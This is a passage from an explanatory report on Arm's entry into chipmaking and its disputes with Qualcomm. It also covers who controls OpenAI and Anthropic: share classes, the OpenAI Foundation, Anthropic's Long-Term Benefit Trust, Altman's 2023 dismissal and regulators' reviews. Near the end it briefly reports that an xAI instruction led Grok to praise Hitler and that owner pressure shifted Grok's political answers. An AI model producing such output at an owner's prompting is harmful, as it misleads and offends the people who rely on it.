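- networking cards with their own processors, which take over jobs such as security and moving data from a server's CPU
- Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies

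The FTC alleged that Nvidia could withhold Arm's technology from competitors in these markets, degrade it, or charge more for it. Nvidia would have owned both businesses outright, so it would have kept the whole gain from winning a competitor's customers. The FTC also feared that Nvidia would see the confidential plans that licensees gave Arm, and that Arm would drop research that helped Nvidia's competitors.

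British and European officials had much the same worries. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported serious concerns about data centres, cars, game consoles and small connected devices, and ministers added a national security review. The European Commission opened its in-depth investigation in October 2021. China had not approved the deal either.

Nvidia offered binding commitments to keep licensing openly and to protect customers' secrets. The Commission judged the offer insufficient, and the CMA was not persuaded that promises about future conduct would work. Such promises would have been hard to write and even harder to enforce. For example, Nvidia could have licensed a new core to a competitor as promised but given the competitor's engineers slow or grudging help with it, and officials would have struggled to prove that the delay was deliberate.

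Nvidia and Arm replied that Arm would struggle to pay for a challenge to Intel and AMD in data centres on its own. That prediction proved wrong. By Arm's count, its share of the servers at the largest cloud companies passed 50% in 2025, even though Nvidia did not own it.

The FTC's trial was set for August 2022, but Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February. SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence. No court ruled on the FTC's allegations, so the case does not establish that the fears of several authorities were correct.

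### A supplier that competes with its customers

Arm presented the AGI CPU on 24 March 2026. The server processor has up to 136 of Arm's own cores, and TSMC manufactures it. Arm named Meta, which helped develop it, as the lead customer. At launch, Arm also listed OpenAI, the software company SAP, the internet services company Cloudflare and the AI chip company Cerebras as customers. OpenAI's inclusion links SoftBank's chip business directly to a lab that SoftBank partly owns, but being listed at launch is weak evidence of how many chips a company will buy.

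Arm has orders from several customers that run into 2027 and is adding capacity to fill them, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Haas told investors in November that he was more confident of reaching the chip's two-year sales target of up to $2 billion. 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*, attributes Haas's greater confidence to supply and customers that Arm had added in the previous 90 days.

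Arm expects annual revenue of about $25 billion by the year to March 2031 (which SoftBank calls fiscal 2030), roughly five times its revenue in the year to March 2026. Haas forecasts that $15 billion or more of this will come from chips, and about $10 billion would come from licences, royalties and compute subsystems.

Even then, chips might be less profitable than licensing. Arm's gross margin was 98.2% in the year to March 2026, when it sold almost only designs. At that margin, $10 billion of licensing would leave about $9.8 billion after direct costs. If chips earned a 50% margin, $15 billion of sales would leave $7.5 billion. On those figures, Arm would be foolish to risk its licensing profit to sell chips.

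But it would not have to risk all of it. Suppose a licensee's server processor sells for $5,000 and carries a 5% royalty, while Arm earns a 50% margin on a $5,000 processor of its own. Arm loses $250 whenever it costs the licensee a sale, and gains $2,500 if the buyer chooses Arm's processor instead. Harming the licensee pays if more than one buyer in ten does so. (The prices and the royalty are invented, since Arm keeps its terms secret.)

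By this reasoning, licensees that sell server processors to other companies are most at risk. Google and Amazon make theirs mainly for their own data centres. If Arm treated them badly, they would be more likely to buy finished chips from AMD than from Arm. Qualcomm wants to sell server processors to companies such as Meta, which Arm also wants as a customer.

The FTC's argument against Nvidia therefore applies in part to Arm. The concern about access to licensees' plans is at least as strong as it was with Nvidia, because Arm can see those plans while it designs a product that competes with some of its licensees' products. The concern about lost sales is weaker for now, because Nvidia already had large businesses to protect in 2021, while Arm will not make its first commercial deliveries until early 2027.

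Arm's entry also gives buyers another choice, which a merger would not have done. Arm says its customers asked for the chip because they wanted an alternative to Intel and AMD. Google and Amazon welcomed its plans, according to Free Malaysia Today, and Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data-centre business, said the competition "keeps us on our toes". Google and Amazon have more reason than Norrod to flatter Arm, since both will need new cores from it, so their praise deserves some caution.

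Arm could design a chip without the regulatory approval that Nvidia needed to buy Arm. An authority that objects now has to show that Arm has broken competition law, which is harder than showing that a merger might cause harm.

### Nuvia and the 2024 trial

Arm's dispute with Qualcomm began over royalties. Nuvia, a start-up led by former Apple engineers, signed an architecture licence with Arm in September 2019 to design server processors. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in March 2021 for about $1.4 billion, cancelled the server project and put the engineers to work on processors for laptops, phones and cars. Qualcomm told Arm that the new work would be covered by its own architecture licence, which it had held since 2013.

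A buyer of Nuvia could not take over its Arm licence without Arm's consent. Arm offered to consent if Qualcomm accepted Nuvia's terms, including its royalty rates, but Qualcomm refused. Arm then ended the licence, demanded that Qualcomm destroy Nuvia's designs, and sued in August 2022.

After Qualcomm announced the purchase, Arm's own staff expected trouble. The trial judge, Noreika (2025), quotes their messages in *Memorandum Opinion*. Some thought that Qualcomm had a "reasonably bombproof arch license". Arm's chief executive complained that Arm had "set up a route for Qualcomm to collapse the payments to Arm". These messages are good evidence that Arm was worried about its income, but not that it was trying to protect a chip business.

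In December 2024 a jury decided that Qualcomm's own licence covered the new processors and that Qualcomm had not broken Nuvia's licence. The jurors could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken it. Gerard Williams, who led the design of the processors, had testified that the finished core contained less than 1% Arm technology, according to TechPowerUp.

Noreika decided that last question in Nuvia's favour in September 2025, because Arm had not proved any harm. Arm had argued that unlicensed use damaged its whole licensing business. But it had refused to hand over its contracts with other customers, and its chief executive had testified that revenue reached record levels after Nuvia's licence ended. Noreika also barred Arm from arguing that it had lost royalties, because it had raised the point too late. Her ruling, which Arm has appealed, therefore leaves open whether Arm lost money.

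Other architecture licensees can take some comfort from Arm's failed attempt to stop Qualcomm, a large customer, from using processor designs. If Arm had won, Qualcomm might have had to give up the cores in its laptop processors. But Qualcomm's protection came from a contract that expires in 2033.

### Qualcomm's complaints to courts and regulators

Qualcomm filed its own suit in April 2024, accusing Arm of withholding material that Qualcomm's licence covered. This included software fixes and the Arm Compliance Kit, a set of tests that check whether a custom core carries out Arm's instructions correctly. A designer without these tests has to delay its processor or risk selling one with faults. Meanwhile, Arm can keep collecting royalties on the designer's older products.

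In October 2024, two months before the Nuvia trial, Arm gave Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would end the architecture licence. The press reported this almost at once. Arm withdrew the notice in January 2025, after losing at trial.

Qualcomm also complained to the European Commission in 2024 that Arm was restricting access to licences and withholding important technology. After winning the Nuvia case, Qualcomm (2025) said that its remaining lawsuit concerned an effort by Arm to favour its own products over its partners'. In November 2025, South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices without notice as part of a similar investigation.

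The American inquiry became public in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FTC was examining whether Arm was illegally trying to monopolise parts of the chip market. The agency wanted to know whether Arm would refuse CPU licences or lower their quality as it developed its own chips. It had already told Arm to preserve its documents.

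Qualcomm's complaints helped to prompt the investigations abroad, so these inquiries should not be counted as separate signs of wrongdoing. No authority has announced a finding against Arm. A complaint from Google, Amazon or another licensee with no lawsuit of its own would be much more persuasive.

### The October 2026 verdict

The second trial began on 5 October 2026, and on 13 October the jury found for Qualcomm on two of its six claims. According to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026), the jury found that Arm had broken the architecture licence and had intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. The jury awarded Qualcomm $1 for each claim.

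Qualcomm said Arm had interfered by leaking the termination notice while Qualcomm was negotiating a chip deal with Meta. Dunya News' *Qualcomm, Arm head to court again in high-stakes contract dispute* (2026) reports that Arm denied breaching the contract and called the harm to Qualcomm's deals speculative. Arm also argued that Qualcomm had itself leaked details of the competition investigations.

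A leak of that kind could do real damage, because a company choosing a server processor expects to use it for years. Meta would have had to wonder whether Qualcomm would still have a licence by Christmas.

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Meta would be among the first buyers of a processor Arm planned to sell, and Reuters reported that Arm and Qualcomm had been competing to supply Meta. If those reports are right, Arm interfered with a licensee's negotiations while trying to win the same customer. This is the best evidence so far that Arm's interest in selling chips has affected how it treats a licensee.

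It is unclear why the jury awarded only $2. California law, which governs the licence, allows a token award when a breach has caused no appreciable loss. The jury may have believed that Arm behaved badly but that Meta would have turned Qualcomm down anyway, or it may have found Qualcomm's estimates of its losses too uncertain. Arm could not prove harm in the earlier Nuvia case, so after two trials neither company has shown a court that the other cost it a substantial amount of money.

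A decision by the judge could cost Arm far more. Qualcomm wants to use a clause in the licence to stop paying royalties for up to five years, which Dunya News estimates could be worth billions of dollars. Before the trial, Noreika was considering whether to strike out the clause. On 22 October she had not yet decided on the request, according to Design & Reuse's *Qualcomm Wins Key Claims Against Arm, but Damages Total Just $2*. Both companies had already declared victory, as Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2* noted.

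Noreika also has to rule, without a jury, on whether Arm negotiated in good faith over the next version of its technology. That ruling may matter more to other licensees than the royalties do. Qualcomm can use what it has already licensed until 2033, but processors without the newest instructions will gradually fall behind. If Arm has to bargain in good faith over each new version, it will find it harder to use upgrades against its competitors. Other licensees would benefit directly only if their contracts contain similar terms.

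### Why the verdict does not prove monopolisation

The jury decided only whether Arm had wronged one company, and breaking a contract does not necessarily break competition law. To prove monopolisation in the United States, the FTC would have to show that Arm has monopoly power in some market and has gained or kept it by excluding competitors in a way that harms competition as a whole.

A case against Qualcomm helped to establish how wide this gap is. The FTC accused the company of monopolisation, partly because it refused to license patents to competing chipmakers. In 2020 an appeals court ruled for Qualcomm. It held that competition law did not require Qualcomm to license those competitors, and that any breach of its promises to do so was a matter for contract or patent law. Arm could now use the same argument against Qualcomm.

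The dates also weaken the case. The Nuvia dispute began in 2021, and Arm threatened to end Qualcomm's licence 17 months before it presented the AGI CPU. A supplier with no chip of its own might have done the same to force a customer to pay more. But companies start designing chips years before they announce them, and exhibits at the 2024 trial showed that Arm's executives had already discussed selling chips. In late 2024, Arm could easily have wanted both royalties and Meta's business.

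Arm denies all of this. In a statement quoted by Free Malaysia Today, it called Qualcomm's allegation of anticompetitive conduct "a desperate and underhanded attempt to obtain leverage" in a commercial dispute. That description is somewhat plausible, since Qualcomm would save a great deal of money if it won. But Arm's denial is harder to believe now that a jury has found that it broke the contract and interfered intentionally.

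Arm's recent results don't suggest that licensees in general are suffering. Its royalties from data centres doubled over the year to September 2026, according to 凤凰网, so its customers are shipping far more Arm-based server chips, paying more for each, or both. Total royalties fell from $715 million in the quarter to June (Arm, 2026) to $670 million in the next. 羅 links the weak growth to high memory prices, which hurt smartphone sales.

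Any harm would be slow to appear in these figures, because a core that Arm licenses today may not earn royalties for two or three years. If Arm gave Google a worse design in 2026, the effect might not reach Google's data centres until 2029. The figures also don't show whether customers stay because they are happy with Arm or because they have no alternative.

There is no public evidence that Arm has treated Google or any other frontier model developer worse to help OpenAI. The harm proved so far was to a chip company, and Arm stood to gain from it through its own sales. Meta, which also trains AI models, may have lost a potential supplier, but it got Arm's processor instead.

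### How easily licensees could leave

Arm would have little power over customers that could quickly move to another instruction set. For servers, the nearest alternative is x86. A cloud company that switched could buy finished processors instead of designing its own. The main drawbacks would be changing its software, paying AMD's or Intel's margins, and possibly using more electricity. Arm claimed at the launch that the AGI CPU was twice as efficient as x86, according to Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. The figure comes from the seller, which had not yet delivered the chip, but even a much smaller advantage would matter to a company with thousands of servers.

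Google has published unusually good evidence on how hard it is to move software to Arm. In October 2025 its engineers reported that they had adapted about 30,000 of the company's applications to run on Arm as well as x86, with tens of thousands still to go. Most of the changes were small, and many were to tests and build settings. They also built an AI agent to do some of the work, and it fixed about 30% of the failures in a trial set without help. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so switching will probably be cheaper for the next company.

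Because these applications still run on x86, Google could move many of them back without rewriting them. It would lose much of what it spent designing Axion, and it would need AMD or Intel to have enough processors to sell. Still, a company in this position can credibly threaten to leave Arm, which is probably the best protection any licensee has. The same threat would be much less credible from a smaller customer that has tested its software only on Arm.

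RISC-V offers more independence but takes longer. It is an open instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010. Anyone can design cores for it without paying for a licence, so no owner could cut a customer off. A chip designer still has to create or buy the cores and needs software that runs on them. In October 2024 the RISC-V organisation approved a common set of features for powerful processors, which gave software companies a stable target. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would bring its software for programming GPUs to servers with RISC-V CPUs.

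Qualcomm is preparing for this option. It bought Ventana, a designer of RISC-V server cores, in December 2025. In October 2026 it bought another RISC-V designer, Akeana, which had developed a server-class test chip with Samsung's foundry, according to *퀄컴, 삼성 파운드리 협력사 '아키아나' 인수…RISC-V 생태계 확장 가속* (이, 2026). A test chip is a long way from a processor that a cloud company would buy by the thousand. But the purchases may help Qualcomm before it sells any such processor, because Arm has to take Qualcomm's threat to leave more seriously when they next negotiate.

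Qualcomm's engineers started designing their first laptop processor in July 2021, according to testimony in the Nuvia case, and laptops containing it went on sale almost three years later, in June 2024. That team was experienced, and Microsoft had already adapted Windows to the instruction set it was using. A first RISC-V server processor could easily take longer, particularly if customers wanted to test their software on it for a year before ordering.

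Phones would be the hardest products to move off Arm. Haas puts Arm's share of smartphones at more than 99%, and no major phone maker sells a mainstream model that uses RISC-V or x86. Many Android apps include code compiled for Arm, so thousands of developers would have to update their apps or rely on translation software, which makes apps run more slowly. Qualcomm still makes much of its money from phones. It probably could not leave Arm entirely before the early 2030s, and its licence gives it until 2033 to do so. Google and Amazon will need new server cores from Arm well before then, but they already run huge numbers of x86 servers.

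## How much control do shareholders have over OpenAI and Anthropic?

A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's whole board, so SoftBank can't appoint any of its directors, though it can elect all of Arm's. At Anthropic, a trust and the company's founders decide who gets board seats, and the two largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, have no vote on them. These investors can still influence the labs in other ways, such as through the conditions they attach to their money and the computing they supply.

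### Shares and powers

| Lab | Holder | Share of the lab's value | Date | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | about 22% (estimate) | March 2026 | Appoints every director, can veto a sale |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 23% or a little more (estimate) | March 2026 | Appoints nobody, has a licence to OpenAI's technology |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | about 13% | October 2026 | Appoints nobody |
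| OpenAI | Nvidia | about 3.5% | March 2026 | Appoints nobody |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about 1.8%, or 5.9% once it has paid in full | March 2026 | Appoints nobody, can hold back $35 billion until OpenAI meets a condition |
| OpenAI | Staff and other investors | roughly a third (estimate) | 2026 | Appoint nobody |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | November 2026 | No general vote |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | November 2026 | No general vote |
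| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | about 10% (estimate) | October 2026 | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | November 2026 | Elects the other four directors |
| Anthropic | Other holders of ordinary shares | roughly half (estimate) | November 2026 | A part of the remaining 49.9% of the general vote |

As a private company, OpenAI publishes few ownership figures. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes as of October 2025 as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for staff and other investors. OpenAI has since sold $122 billion of new shares, bringing its value to $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The stake of any holder that bought none of these shares would have shrunk by about a seventh, which would take the Foundation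 from 26% to about 22% (26% × 730/852). Microsoft would have fallen to about 23%, but Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that it invested some more money.

*Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an unofficial ownership table that spread online in April 2026, lists Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as 26.79%. Parameter, a news site, cites the same table for a figure of 25.8% for the OpenAI Foundation. Someone seems to have compiled the table from public filings and private share sales. Both figures are probably too high. A 25.8% stake would have been worth about $220 billion at the new price, but OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* puts the Foundation's stake at just over $180 billion. The table also counts all $50 billion that Amazon promised, although $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technical milestone. According to the table, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,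 owns no shares.

### Who appoints OpenAI's directors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the subsidiary could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. A reorganisation in October 2025 removed that limit and gave every investor ordinary shares. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

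The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what they carry. The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to:

- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines
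- create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors
- issue more Class N shares or weaken the rights of existing ones

An investor who bought 60% of OpenAI's value would therefore still need the Foundation's consent to sell the company. But the Foundation's board could end this arrangement by giving up the Class N shares. The Foundation must tell California's Attorney General 21 days before it agrees to a change that would remove its right to appoint directors. That leaves time for a lawsuit, but the Attorney General has no explicit veto.

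Shareholders have even less say over safety. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments before agreeing not to object to the reorganisation, according to Delaware News (2025).

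OpenAI's first proposal would have given investors more control than the final terms do. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, the proposal would at best have required directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The final terms require a public report each year on progress towards the mission. In September 2026, the coalition said it was still waiting for the first one (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

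The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the reorganisation took effect, the Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised to take one more director off the company's board within a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the board members as largely deferring to Altman. If they do, the Foundation protects OpenAI's management from shareholders but gives the public much less protection against what management does.

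In a Philadelphia Inquirer article (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, when it dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated in less than a week.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft had by then promised OpenAI about $13 billion and had a claim on a large part of OpenAI's future profits. But Microsoft had no seat on the board and no right to be consulted, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

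Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would start a new AI lab at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them. Unlike most employers, it could also offer them access to OpenAI's models, which it had licensed, and to the computers that trained them, which it owned. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

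Altman was back within days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. The two causes are hard to separate because the employees also had financial reasons to revolt. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

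Microsoft probably mattered most by making the employees' threat to resign believable. Without its offer, they could still have resigned, but they would have scattered among several companies and left their models behind. An investor with the same claim on profits but no computers could not have made that offer. The offer also would not have achieved much if the employees had sided with the board.

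Microsoft couldn't dictate the settlement. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board, and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024. Microsoft could send a non-voting observer to board meetings, a right it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

### SoftBank's condition

In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. The total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. Similarly, investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years.

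OpenAI finished the reorganisation on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Missing the deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. The risk of losing that much money must have made OpenAI hurry. SoftBank's condition also ensured that investors would get what they wanted most, ordinary shares with no limit on profits.

SoftBank seems to have had much less effect on who would control the new company. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would lose control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. SoftBank's money depended on a reorganisation, and SoftBank accepted one that left the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general, who owned no shares, therefore had more influence over who controls OpenAI than SoftBank, which had tens of billions of dollars at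 stake.

SoftBank's threat had also become less believable by October. The reorganisation valued Microsoft's 27% stake at about $135 billion, which implies $500 billion for all of OpenAI. SoftBank had agreed to buy its shares at a valuation of $300 billion, including the new money. The $20 billion of shares it could have refused to buy would therefore have been worth about $33 billion at the new price (20 × 500/300). By refusing, SoftBank would have given up a paper gain of about $13 billion, and OpenAI could probably have sold the shares to someone else for more.

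Microsoft had a stronger position. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article by a freelance journalist, reports that Microsoft could have blocked the reorganisation and agreed to it in exchange for new terms and its stake. Fortune (2025) lists some of those terms. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most valuable work better than people), whichever came first. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its rights to any consumer devices OpenAI makes.

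Each investor could hold something back, but OpenAI could have replaced SoftBank's money. It had no substitute for Microsoft's consent.

### Anthropic's owners without votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US markets regulator on 26 October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
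|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
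| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Class N shares, but with different voting rights. OpenAI's give its Foundation power over the whole board. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's, which carry no general vote. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) takes the percentages for Amazon and Google from the final prospectus. Both would be slightly lower if they counted the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Google bought about $10 billion of its stake in a private sale alongside the public one. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC bought shares in the same sale, and all of these are Class N too. A contract limits the size of Google's holding. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects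 Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google would have received a note, a kind of loan, for any money that would have taken it over the limit.

These stakes are attractive to investors even without votes. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have much more voting power than their ownership stakes alone would give them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts the stake of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about 2%. A majority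 of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people with less than 6% of Anthropic's value can outvote all the other shareholders on general matters.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders can give away almost all of their ordinary shares without losing control.

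Investors used to have slightly more say. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. The new charter has no such seat. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' new power. Enough of them must have agreed, perhaps because they cared more about a successful listing than about keeping their votes.

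### The trust that elects Anthropic's majority

At Anthropic, founders with 50.1% of the vote can elect only three of the seven directors, although that share would give them control of most companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of these appointments needs an additional approval. The trust has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose their own successors. The four in office in October included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

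Nobody outside Anthropic can yet be sure how independent the trust is. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't disclose how large that majority had to be. When loops wrote in October 2026, the trust's governing agreement was still private, and so was a voting agreement that might affect which directors the trust chose.

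Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, managers and their staff are best placed to remove this check on management, and Amazon and Google still could not remove it. He also thinks the trustees look suited to good corporate governance in general but less suited to AI safety.

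Management already has a small role in the trust's affairs. The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

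Outside shareholders may not gain much control when the founders leave. After the Class F share disappears, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares would need several elections to replace the directors that the trust doesn't choose.

### Labs that went against their investors

How the labs acted when an investor disagreed with them is better evidence of whether they will resist investors than how votes are divided on paper.

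Anthropic's disagreement with Nvidia is the clearest case of a lab publicly opposing one of its investors. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attacked the sale of advanced AI chips to China and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia was lobbying for those sales, but it still bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026. Nvidia either had no way to punish Anthropic or didn't think the dispute was worth losing a customer over.

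Anthropic also resisted pressure in early 2026, in a dispute with the US Defense Department over its refusal to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. Reuters reported in March that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic kept both restrictions and sued the government. This is weaker evidence that Anthropic can resist Amazon, since nobody has shown that Jassy asked Amodei to give in.

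OpenAI has gone against Microsoft's commercial interests several times. It bought computing power from Microsoft's competitors, and in February 2026 it made a large agreement with Amazon, Microsoft's biggest rival in cloud services. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action because it believed the agreement might break its contract with OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI changed that contract in April. According to Daiwa Institute of Research, the change ended exclusivity and freed OpenAI to make large deals with others.

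Microsoft relied on the contract when it objected to the Amazon deal. This suggests that it could not stop the deal as a shareholder, even with about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, more than any other investor.

Anthropic has avoided depending on one investor for computing power. Amazon is its main cloud provider, but Anthropic also has large agreements with Google and SpaceX, according to GIC, the Singaporean state fund that invests in Anthropic. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's, although Amazon would presumably have preferred exclusivity.

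### What the authorities found

In January 2025, FTC staff described rights of consultation, control and exclusivity that varied among the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. A consultation right requires a lab to inform its investor, or ask for its views, before some decisions. Control rights go further and let the investor restrict what the lab does. Exclusivity might limit where a lab buys computing or which companies it sells its models through.

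The staff read the confidential contracts and found that they gave the cloud companies powers that would not appear in any list of shareholders. Because of that confidentiality, the staff mostly did not reveal which company had which right. They also described the deals as they stood before the major changes of October 2025 and April 2026, so their findings are now a poor guide to Microsoft and OpenAI.

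British law recognises several degrees of influence over a company. The lowest is material influence, which means that an investor can affect the company's commercial policy but not determine it. An investor that determines the policy in practice has de facto control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a move from one degree to the next as a merger.

| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
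|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, no merger to review | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, no merger to review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, no merger to review | Microsoft had material influence but had not gained de facto control |

The three decisions had similar outcomes but quite different reasons. The CMA never had to settle whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because the deal fell below the legal thresholds. Anthropic's UK sales at the time did not exceed £70 million a year. They are almost certainly higher than that now, since Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and at that rate £70 million would be less than 0.2% of a year's sales.

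The CMA did examine Google's influence over Anthropic. It considered Google's shareholder rights, which did not include votes, and whether Anthropic relied on Google for computing or distribution. Anthropic could get both elsewhere, and the CMA decided that Google could not materially influence its policy. Google's stake has since become far more valuable, and Anthropic has ordered much more computing from Google, so the CMA might be less certain if it looked again.

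The inquiry into Microsoft began in December 2023, soon after Altman's return to OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, even though it had never appointed a voting director, and described its current influence as high. But the CMA didn't think Microsoft determined OpenAI's commercial policy. One reason was that OpenAI depended less on Microsoft after a change in January 2025 let it buy more computing from other companies. A senior CMA official added that the decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

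### One person with most of the votes

Control works very differently at xAI, which develops the Grok models. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and no foundation or trust chooses SpaceX's directors. Before the purchase, Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares but about 79% of the votes, according to its filings with the US communications regulator.

Musk also controlled xAI before he combined the two companies, and he used that control to shape what its model, Grok, told people. In the summer of 2025 he publicly complained about some of Grok's answers. In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. The New York Times asked several versions of Grok the same political questions and found that, by July, the answers to more than half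 had moved to the right.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon or Google has changed the political answers of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The people who could do so most easily are probably Altman at OpenAI, who seems to own none of the company, and Amodei and the other founders at Anthropic.

### Votes, money or supply

The most important votes are those that can be used to replace the chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation holds them at OpenAI, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust and, for three board seats, the founders hold them at Anthropic. Outside investors' influence comes from what the labs still need from them.

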